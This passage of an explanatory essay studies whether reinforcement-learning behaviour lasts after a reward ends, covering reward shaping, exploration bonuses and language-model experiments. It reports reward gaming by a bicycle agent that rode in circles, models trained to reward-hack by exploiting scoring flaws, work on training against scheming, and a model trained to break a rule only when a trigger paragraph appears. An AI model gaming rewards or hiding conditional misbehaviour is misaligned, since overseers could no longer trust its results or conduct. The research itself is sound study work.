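The subsidy may still have no lasting effect relative to a control. An identical agent that never received the subsidy would go from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9 in about 33 time units. The subsidised agent keeps investing, but the post-incentive effect disappears because the control catches up.

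A temporary subsidy matters much more when the agent almost never tries investing. From p = 0.001, the agent reaches p = 0.5 after about 440 time units with the subsidy and about 1,270 without it. If a developer stopped training at 1,000 units, only the subsidised agent would invest.

If investing neither gains nor loses reward, Δ is zero and the training rule doesn't change p. Real training estimates rewards from samples, so errors can still raise or lower θ. Developers also often use entropy regularisation, an extra reward for unpredictable choices, which Mei and colleagues show can speed up learning. With two actions that otherwise earn equal reward, it moves p towards 0.5, so investment that the subsidy had raised to 98% would slowly fall to 50%.

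### How a worse option can prolong investing

With only two actions, investing starts to decline as soon as the subsidy ends. A third action can delay the decline. Suppose that, after the subsidy ends, the myopic agent counts −1 for investing, 0 for resting and −10 for a blunder. If it invests 97% of the time, rests 1% and blunders 2%, its average reward is −1.17, which is lower than the −1 it counts for investing.

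Investing is slightly better than that average, so its weight rises at a rate of 0.97 × 0.17, or about 0.16. Resting is much better than average, but the agent rarely does it, so its weight rises at only 0.01 × 1.17, or about 0.01. For a while, investing's lead over resting grows even though resting now earns more reward.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping. Their example has three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that starts by choosing them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. At first, both better actions earn more than the policy's low average reward, but the second-best starts out five times as likely as the best, so its probability grows faster. The policy then concentrates on the second-best action, and standard training needs over 7,000 updates to escape. When they swapped the two smaller starting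 probabilities, the policy reached the best action quickly.

In this simple setting, standard training still finds the best action eventually. But a previously rewarded behaviour that survives thousands of further updates may last only because training is temporarily stuck. How long it lasts also depends on the algorithm. Mei and Osband analyse an algorithm from Osband's earlier work that gives little weight to updates from rare actions with worse-than-average results. In the same example, this algorithm stops being stuck much sooner.

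### Potential-based shaping

Investing was the best action for the myopic agent only while the subsidy lasted. Developers would usually prefer a shaping reward that speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts a well-known failure from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward over and over.

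Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The developer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close it is to the goal. Moving from s to the next situation, s′, then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives the potential of each situation on arrival and loses it on leaving. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that this doesn't change which policy is best. Along any path, the potentials in between cancel, and what remains is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation and s_T is the situation after T steps. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as the path gets longer. The second term is the same whatever the agent does, so riding in circles earns no extra reward. For tasks that end,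 developers usually set the final potential to zero.

In the investment example, suppose the agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and the developer assigns a potential of 1.67 to the situation after investing and zero to every other situation. Investing then earns an immediate shaping reward of 0.9 × 1.67, or 1.5, which is as much as the subsidy. One step later the agent loses 1.67, which is also 1.5 when discounted. The gain and loss cancel, so Δ is still +0.8.

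For a fully myopic agent, γ is zero and the formula becomes

F = −Φ(s)

This depends on the agent's current situation but not on its action, so it adds the same amount to investing and not investing. Δ therefore stays at −1, and potential-based shaping cannot make a fully myopic agent invest.

Changing the potential during training doesn't help. Bahrpeyma describes a theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that extends the guarantee to potentials that vary over time. The theorem covers the case where γ is zero, in which the extra reward at each moment is still the same for every action.

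Using a potential that also depends on the action doesn't make a fully myopic agent more likely to invest. The agent can get extra reward for investing, since −Φ(s, a) can be higher for that action. But *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must then add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates when it chooses an action. For a fully myopic agent, this exactly cancels the extra reward.

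A developer could also leave γ at 0.9 in the shaping formula while training an agent that ignores later rewards. The agent would invest because it would receive the shaping bonus and ignore the later deduction. But the guarantee holds only if the formula uses the agent's own discount factor. Otherwise, the shaping reward is just another subsidy, and the agent will stop investing if training continues without it.

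Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward may change which policy is best, unless the developer can make further assumptions about the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can do this. Some methods therefore shrink the shaping reward during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes one, called PIES, that is designed to restore the original best policy by the end. For the myopic agent in the example, that policy is not to invest.

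### A temporary drop after harmless shaping

Removing a potential-based reward can disturb an agent even when investing is worthwhile without that reward. Some agents learn by estimating the value of each action and usually taking the one with the highest estimate. With the potential of 1.67, such an agent correctly estimates the value of investing at 0.8. But it estimates the value of the situation after investing at only 0.33, because there it would gain 2 and lose the 1.67.

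When the developer removes the shaping reward, the agent stops receiving 1.5 for investing but still expects the deduction that used to follow. If each experience moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its new target, the estimated value of investing drops from 0.8 to about 0.22 over roughly ten investments. It then recovers as the agent learns that the deduction no longer happens.

An investment worth less than about 0.58 would temporarily look worse than doing nothing. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value would then stop investing and never gather the experience that would correct its estimate. This drop in investment resembles crowding out, but an outdated estimate causes it.

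A developer can avoid this by putting the guidance into the agent's starting estimates, which leaves no shaping reward to remove. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose initial estimates are based on the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping reward. Bahrpeyma cautions that this equivalence may not hold for large neural networks.

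### Bonuses for exploring

Some shaping rewards shrink without a developer removing them. An exploration bonus rewards an agent for visiting unfamiliar situations or learning something new. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a common version in which the bonus is one divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has encountered a situation. The bonus is 1 at the first encounter, 0.1 at the hundredth and 0.01 at the ten-thousandth.

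A temporary bonus can have a lasting effect by leading an agent to a reward it would otherwise have missed. Imagine an agent choosing between two doors. The left door always gives a reward of 1 and the right door always gives 3, but the agent starts out expecting nothing from either. If it happens to try the left door first, it receives 1 and, without a bonus, never tries the right door.

Suppose each try also earns a bonus of 2 divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that door, counting the current try. A fifth try of the left door is then worth 1 plus a bonus of 0.89. A first try of the right door earns the full bonus of 2, so the agent opens it and discovers the payoff of 3. It will keep choosing that door after the bonus has gone. If the right door had paid only 0.5, the agent would have gone back to the left one as the bonus shrank.

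In this example, the agent keeps what it discovered after it stops exploring. Similarly, the students in the paid class in the earlier example kept some of what they had learned after they stopped revising for the extra hour. A fully myopic agent, however, keeps using a discovery only if the reward is immediate. If the reward of 3 arrived one step after the agent opened the right door, the agent would count it as nothing and return to the left.

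There is good evidence that a small immediate penalty can stop a learning agent from exploring. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find an invisible path by trial and error. Five kinds of agent with memory succeeded 14% to 20% of the time. When each step off the path carried a penalty of 1/128 of the reward for success, they all fell to 0%, although the penalty didn't change the best possible policy. Adding either of two exploration bonuses raised their success to between 13% and 59%, depending on the bonus and the type of memory. Agents without memory still succeeded at most 1% of the time, probably because they couldn't retain what they had found. The bonuses stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment doesn't test whether the gains would outlast them.

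Not every exploration bonus fades. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a bonus for surprising outcomes may keep rewarding pure noise. The agent could then keep returning to a place it already understands well because the outcomes there are random, which can leave it with a worse final policy. They prove that a bonus for reducing the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works (information gain) shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain.

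Viteri and colleagues show how a bonus can also encourage the wrong kind of exploring. They imagine a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, an agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or turn on a display of random digits and colours. If the agent earns rewards only for surprise, its best policy is always to choose the display. When the bonus ends, it has seen many new patterns but has not inspected the machine to learn whether the alarm will ring.

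### What the simple model leaves out

The policy with one weight makes a choice in a single situation, but in a neural network the same weights affect behaviour in many situations. Suppose one weight controls investing in two settings, with Δ equal to +0.8 in the first and −1 in the second. If training visits them equally often, the average Δ is −0.1 and investing declines in both. If 60% of training takes place in the first setting, the average is +0.08 and investing lasts in both. A behaviour can therefore last in a setting where it lowers reward, or disappear in one where it raises it.

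Shared weights also weaken the mathematical guarantees. Mei and Osband prove that, with separate weights for each situation, the method they analyse eventually finds the best policy. They also construct an example with shared weights in which the method can settle permanently on a worse policy. When they tested it on images of handwritten digits, using a network with shared weights, it still recovered from a bad start faster than standard training. The counterexample shows that the guarantee can fail, but not how often it fails in practice.

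A penalty for departing from an earlier policy can stop extinction altogether. Developers often add one when they train language models. With the standard penalty, the policy settles where

odds of investing = odds under the earlier policy × e^(Δ/k)

and k is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier policy is the subsidised one, which invests 98% of the time, so its odds are 49 to 1. With Δ at −1 and k at 0.5, the new policy settles at 87% and stays there, although investing costs reward. A weaker penalty, with k at 0.2, leaves it at 25%. If the developer instead uses the policy from before the subsidy, which invested 10% of the time, the stronger penalty leaves investing at less than 2%. Two developers could remove the same reward and get opposite results because they saved the earlier policy at different times.

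Whether investment lasts can also depend on the situation. In the general formula from Mei and colleagues, learning in each situation is proportional to how often the policy visits it. If each situation has its own weights, training can eliminate investment in the situations it still visits and leave it unchanged in those it no longer visits. A developer who tests only the situations still visited in training would miss the investment that remains elsewhere.

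A change in context can undermine the prediction for frozen weights too. Suppose the instructions mentioned the subsidy whenever it was available, and the agent learned to invest only when it saw that mention. If the developer removes both the subsidy and the mention, the agent stops investing immediately, even though its weights have not changed.

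## Experiments on trained models after a reward changes or ends

The one-weight policy gives exact predictions, but language models are far more complicated. Researchers have recently trained these models to behave in a certain way and then changed the reward or trained them on something else. None of these experiments is as simple as ending a payment, because the later training opposed the behaviour in some and was unrelated to it in others.

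### Credit for using the right language

A language model given a math problem in Spanish may reason in English. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, tried to change this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They first trained it to imitate solutions written in six languages, then used reinforcement learning in two phases. In the first phase, a response earned 0.7 for a correct answer and up to 0.3 for being in the right language. Wrong answers could therefore still earn 0.3, and they received between 44% and 82% of all the reward. In the second phase, wrong answers earned nothing, but correct ones could still earn the extra 0.3 for language.

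Li and colleagues also rewarded a copy of the imitation-trained model for correct answers alone. The table gives averages for the five languages other than English.

| | Right language | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 39.8% | 76.2% |
| After imitation training | 99.4% | 61.4% |
| Then both phases of language credit | 99.8% | 60.1% |
| Or then reward for correctness alone | 8.7% | 60.5% |

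After the second phase, about 40% of the model's responses were wrong, and almost all of these were in the right language, although that no longer earned anything in a wrong response. The model starts writing in some language long before it reaches an answer, so using the right one still raises the reward it can expect. Late in the second phase, about 44% of the training responses were both correct and in the right language, so the language credit was worth about 0.13 per response on average, compared with up to 0.3 before. Because the credit shrank but didn't disappear, the simple theory predicts that the behaviour will continue, and this result doesn't show that the behaviour outlasted its reward.

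The model rewarded for correctness alone went back to English. The reward didn't depend on language, but it probably favoured English indirectly. After imitation training, 21% of the non-English responses never finished, compared with 3% of the English ones. The non-English failures were mostly because the model got stuck repeating itself. An unfinished solution usually gets no reward, so switching to English early in training would have raised the reward. Li and colleagues used no penalty for departing from the earlier policy, so nothing in the training kept the model using the language it had learned to use.

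Neither version tests what happens when a language reward ends. One kept earning part of the reward, and the other had learned the behaviour by imitation and had never earned any. To test that, the researchers would need to keep training the model that had earned the language reward, but for correctness alone. They also trained each version only once, and the second phase used shorter responses and larger batches than the other runs. They argue that such differences can't explain a gap of 91 percentage points in language use, which seems right.

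A smaller experiment in the same work shows that training can remove a behaviour in situations that never came up in training. When the problem was in English but the instructions asked for reasoning in Russian, the imitation-trained model complied 94.2% of the time, but only 9.2% after both phases of language credit. The problem and the instructions had been in the same language in every training prompt, so no reward had discouraged answering an English problem in Russian. If each situation had its own weights, the model should have kept complying. The test used only 30 problems, but a drop of 85 points is too large to be chance.

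### A preference that lasted and one that faded

The closest case to a reward that simply ends is an experiment on arbitrary preferences. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow a short constitution, a written list of rules about its character. Two of the rules were preferences that the original model lacked, one for six listed cheeses over six others and one for American companies over foreign ones. The researchers taught the rules through documents that described them, then through example answers, and finally through a reward from another model that judged whether each answer followed the constitution. By the end, the models almost always chose the favored cheese and the American company.

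The researchers then trained the models further. Some of this training rewarded breaking other rules in the constitution, but the control runs did not. In two of the controls, models that had completed all three stages were trained on ordinary programming tasks, with no further reward for following the constitution, and ended up choosing the American option 59.5% and 77.0% of the time. In another set of controls, which used harmless requests, the models still chose the listed cheeses 90.0% to 99.7% of the time, but chose the American option 18.8% to 89.0% of the time. The range for the American option is hard to interpret because some of these runs began before the reward stage, when the preference for American companies was different.

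Both preferences went through the same later training, so its length can't explain why only one lasted. Khursheed and colleagues don't establish the cause. Taking sides between countries may conflict with the balanced tone that training on ordinary requests tends to encourage, while a taste in cheese does not. The later training would then have weakened one preference without anyone intending it. Developers may therefore find it hard to predict whether new training will change an old behaviour.

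Continuing to reward the constitution on some of the prompts did not preserve the American preference, which ended at 18.8% to 52.3% in those controls. Perhaps few of the prompts let the models favour one country over another, so the judge rarely had anything relevant to reward.

The cheese preference did not always last either. After training that rewarded breaking a different rule, one model chose the listed cheese on 359 of 360 questions. After another run of the same training from the same starting model, the model chose it on only 46.4% of questions. A developer who had done only the first run would have concluded that the preference was permanent.

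These experiments also can't show whether a preference taught by reward alone would last, because the documents and example answers had taught both preferences before the reward stage began.

### When later training opposes the behaviour

Rewarding the opposite behaviour removed trained behaviour more reliably. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for breaking one of the rules under certain conditions. Halfway through this training, the original model broke the rule on 82% of test requests and the models with a constitution broke it on 60%, but by the end the rates were about the same. The constitution delayed the change, but a model whose constitution left the rule out was delayed about as much, so the delay didn't come from what the constitution said about that rule.

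More of the earlier training survived in situations unlike those in the later training. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded models for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. This later training used only programming tasks, and the models learned to cheat on them. But on written tasks with an exploitable scoring rule, the models with a constitution still cheated only about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

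In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a model using reinforcement learning in which 5% of the training data rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. They then trained both this model and one that had not been through the reinforcement learning to behave badly in one field, health. On two health tests, scored from 0 to 1, the model with the earlier training lost 0.26 points on average and the other lost 0.33. On three broader tests of good behaviour, they lost 0.10 and 0.36 respectively.

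If the model with the earlier training was already ahead on the broader tests, its lead grew because the comparison model got worse faster. The persistence ratio would then be above 1, but that would not mean the first model's good behaviour had become stronger, since both models got worse.

Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding good traits. In most of their other tests, the comparison model had received the same amount of reinforcement learning without rewards for those traits, but here they used a model from before any reinforcement learning. Extensive reinforcement learning of any kind may make behaviour harder to change later, so it's not clear that rewarding the traits made the difference.

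Khursheed and colleagues describe mixed results from other work. In one case, the effects of training against scheming, or covertly pursuing unwanted goals, weakened only slightly during later training for ability. In another, a small share of conflicting examples erased what models had learned from documents about good behaviour.

### Whether anything like crowding out occurs

One of the language results looks like crowding out, because the behaviour ended below its starting level. The released Qwen model used the right language 39.8% of the time. It then learned to do so almost always, but after further training for correctness alone, it did so only 8.7% of the time. Before this training, it had used the right language almost every time for Chinese and Russian and almost never for Spanish, French and Arabic. Since the final average over the five languages was 8.7%, the rates for Chinese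 and Russian must each have fallen to 44% or less.

There is little reason to think that earlier training in the right language caused this loss. Rewarding correctness may push this model towards English whatever it learned before. To test this, Li and colleagues would have to give the released model the same correctness reward without first teaching it the languages. If that model also dropped to about 9%, the loss would not be a case of crowding out.

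A reward could also do harm by making a model slower to learn later. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, compared pairs of copies of a small language model in a two-step game. Both copies in a pair received the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depended on its own answers. The design comes from experiments on learned helplessness, in which many dogs that had been unable to stop electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided.

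When the copies went on to learn a new task, in all eight pairs the copies whose rewards had depended on their answers learned faster than those given arbitrary rewards. The copies given arbitrary rewards learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards. This is some evidence against general harm from rewards, but Schulz did not measure whether the copies kept giving the rewarded answers once the rewards stopped.

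Inoculation prompting more closely resembles the psychologists' experiments. Nevan Wichers and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to keep an unwanted behaviour from spreading beyond training. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, when developers instruct a model to misbehave during training, it is less likely to misbehave later without the instruction. They add that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used a similar method to reduce the wider misconduct that can follow when a model learns reward hacking.

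If a model's instructions ask for a behaviour, training can reinforce following the instruction without making the behaviour more likely in general. This resembles self-perception in people, where an award for drawing gives a child another explanation for why she draws.

The comparison is limited because the technique adds an instruction, not a reward, and the two effects are measured against different baselines. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves 5% of the time before training. Ordinary training raises this to 60%, while training with the instruction raises it to 15%, measured after the instruction is removed. The technique has prevented most of the increase, but the model still misbehaves more than it did before training. Crowding out would require the rate to fall below the original 5%.

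The explanation doesn't require a loss of interest either. The model may have learned to behave in a certain way only when the prompt asks for it. Khursheed and colleagues trained this kind of condition into a model by rewarding it for breaking a rule only when a request began with a particular paragraph. By the end, it broke the rule on 96% of test requests with the paragraph and on fewer than 1% without it. However, their training rewarded the distinction directly, whereas inoculation relies on the model learning it without such a reward.

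Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which documents that described reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misbehaviour once a model had learned to hack.

The same mechanism would be a problem for a developer who wants a behaviour to last. If a model is rewarded for checking its work and every training prompt asks it to check, it may learn to check only when asked. Leaving the request out of some training prompts might prevent this, but none of these experiments tested that.

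### Small networks with and without a memory of old rewards

Small simulated learners are easier to study, because researchers can control everything the learner has experienced. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, trained small networks to choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. The 144 situations differed in how much was at stake on each side. In 60 of them, the training environment always favoured the rule. The networks first trained in this environment for 20,000 rounds, or about 139 per situation. For the next 3,000 rounds, only finishing the task earned a reward, so the later training directly opposed the rule.

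After each round, some networks trained only on the newest result, while others used replay, training on examples drawn from everything they had experienced so far. Both kinds learned to predict the probability that each action would be rewarded, and chose each action with that probability.

In the 60 situations where the rule had always won, the networks without replay broke it more than 97% of the time after about 500 rounds of the new training. The networks with full replay broke it 12% of the time after all 3,000 rounds, mostly because of the mix of results they had stored. By then a network had about 160 stored results for each situation, and about 21 of them, or 13%, favoured breaking the rule.

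The network with replay was therefore still learning from the old rewards. It was more like someone who receives most of last year's payments again each week than someone whose payments have stopped. Its violations would keep rising as new results accumulated and reach about half once the new results outnumbered the old.

The first violation can also come early, even when the violation rate is low. Brennan and colleagues calculate that a learner with 100 earlier experiences of following a rule, and no other reason to follow it, would need 100 opposing experiences before it broke the rule half the time, but would more likely than not break it at least once within the first 12 of them.

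The training method mattered as much as the memory. Some networks trained directly on the rewards for their own actions, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works in language models. Without replay, these networks always broke the rule after about 10 new experiences of each situation. With full replay, they never broke it in those 60 situations, while networks trained by the other method with the same memory broke it 12% of the time. Neither result is therefore a general estimate of how long trained behaviour lasts.

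Replay preserves bad behaviour too. When the researchers reversed the order and rewarded only task completion for the first 2,000 rounds, the networks with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of better training. The networks that used only the newest result were breaking it less than 10% of the time within about 30 rounds.

### Training aids that a policy can absorb

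Developers sometimes help a system act during training, then remove the help when they put the system to use. They can do this once the system can produce the same actions alone. In *Action Shaping*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied when systems reach that point, mainly using simulated robots and similar control tasks.

They added a correction to the action that the policy chose, multiplied by an adjustable number that acted as a volume control. Here is a simplified version with a single input z:

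action = wz + αhz

The agent's action is the policy's output, wz, plus α times the aid's output, hz. If w = 2, h = 2 and α = 0.5, the action is 3z. If w = 3 and α = 0, the action is still 3z, but the policy produces all of it. Training can therefore transfer the aid's contribution to the policy without changing the agent's action at any point.

Both settings earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor either one. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified form of training, that random noise in the updates gradually moves α towards zero. In their full experiments, α usually rose early in training and then fell by itself, though on some tasks it had not fallen all the way by the end.

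If the aid instead supplies something like z², no value of w can reproduce it in every situation, so the policy can't replace the aid by adjusting w alone. Removing the aid then hurts performance. The table shows how much the score drops when the aid is removed at the end of training, on a scale where 0 and 1 are fixed reference scores for each task.

| Arrangement | Cost of removing the aid |
|---|---|
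| Linear aid, trainable linear output | 0.001 to 0.006 |
| Linear aid, policy frozen from the start | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Nonlinear aid, trainable linear output | 0.44 to 0.78 |
| Linear aid, nonlinear output | 0.35 to 0.38 |
| The same, with a linear path added to the output | About 0 |

The first two rows come from 20 tasks and the others from six of those tasks. The last two rows are the best evidence for the explanation, because they differ only in whether the policy's final layer can reproduce the aid exactly. Removing a nonlinear aid still lowered performance by 0.91 after three times as much training.

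The timing of removal also mattered. When Chen and colleagues removed a linear aid around the point where it contributed most, the agents lost about 0.1. When they removed it at the end of training on the same tasks, the loss was too small to distinguish from zero. In their tests, removal caused no loss on average where the aid's contribution had dropped below a tenth of its peak. A developer can therefore track the contribution and wait until it has almost disappeared before removing the aid.

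The benefit of an aid can last after the aid is removed. On 26 Atari games, agents that never had an aid scored 0.154, compared with 0.170 for agents with the aid and 0.183 after the researchers removed it. Taken at face value, these scores give a persistence ratio of 1.8, but the differences between them are small.

These agents' rewards never changed, and the agents did not keep training after they lost the aid, so the experiments do not test extinction. They do offer a test to use before removing other kinds of support, which is whether the policy can produce the behaviour without them.

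### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies rewards a system for exploring, gathering information, using a tool or checking its work, and then removes that reward while training continues. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a related subject, but they added a reward partway through training rather than removing one, so their study can't show what happens when a reward ends. They first trained language models on the models' own answers without scoring them, then introduced rewards for correct ones. Across six models, this raised average mathematics scores by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points compared with using rewards throughout.

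None of the experiments involves a myopic agent with an investment to make, either. In the language experiment, the reward at the end of a solution counted in full towards every word that led to it, so the training was not myopic. The small networks made one choice at a time, and those choices had no later payoff.

A direct test could use an agent that can look something up before answering a question. The agent would face the same immediate penalty, later benefit and temporary subsidy as in the earlier investment example. The experiment would need at least four groups.

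| Group | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Subsidy ends and training continues | How much looking up remains |
| No subsidy, same total training | What the agent would have done anyway |
| Subsidy continues throughout | Whether looking up would have declined even with the reward |
| Subsidy ends and training stops | Whether the agent needs some sign that the subsidy is available |

If the first group ended up looking things up less often than the second, that would correspond to crowding out. If it looked things up more often, the subsidy would have had a lasting effect. The researchers should run every group twice, once with a myopic agent and once with an agent that counts the later reward. The second agent's control group may catch up, so the comparison has to run long enough to show whether the difference lasts.

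A fifth group could learn to look things up by imitating examples until it did so as often as the subsidised agents. If both groups then lost the behaviour at the same speed, learning it through reward rather than imitation would make little difference to how long it lasted. We can't tell this from the language and constitution experiments, because both used imitation before reward.

The researchers would also need to decide in advance whether to replay old experience or penalise departures from an earlier policy, since either can sustain a behaviour after its reward has ended. They should test the agents on questions unlike those in the later training, both with and without mentioning the subsidy. Finally, they could restore the subsidy and measure how quickly each group returns to looking things up, because Schulz's copies differed in how fast they learned even where the difference had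 not shown in their answers.

Brennan and colleagues have proposed a related experiment in which a language model first learns a rule from human feedback and then trains on task completion alone. They would vary how long the first phase lasts and whether the model replays old experience, to test how well the rule lasts when later training works against it. Much of the same design could test investment if the first phase gave the model extra reward for looking things up instead of teaching it a rule. Each condition would need several runs, because the cheese preference varied so much between runs of the same training.
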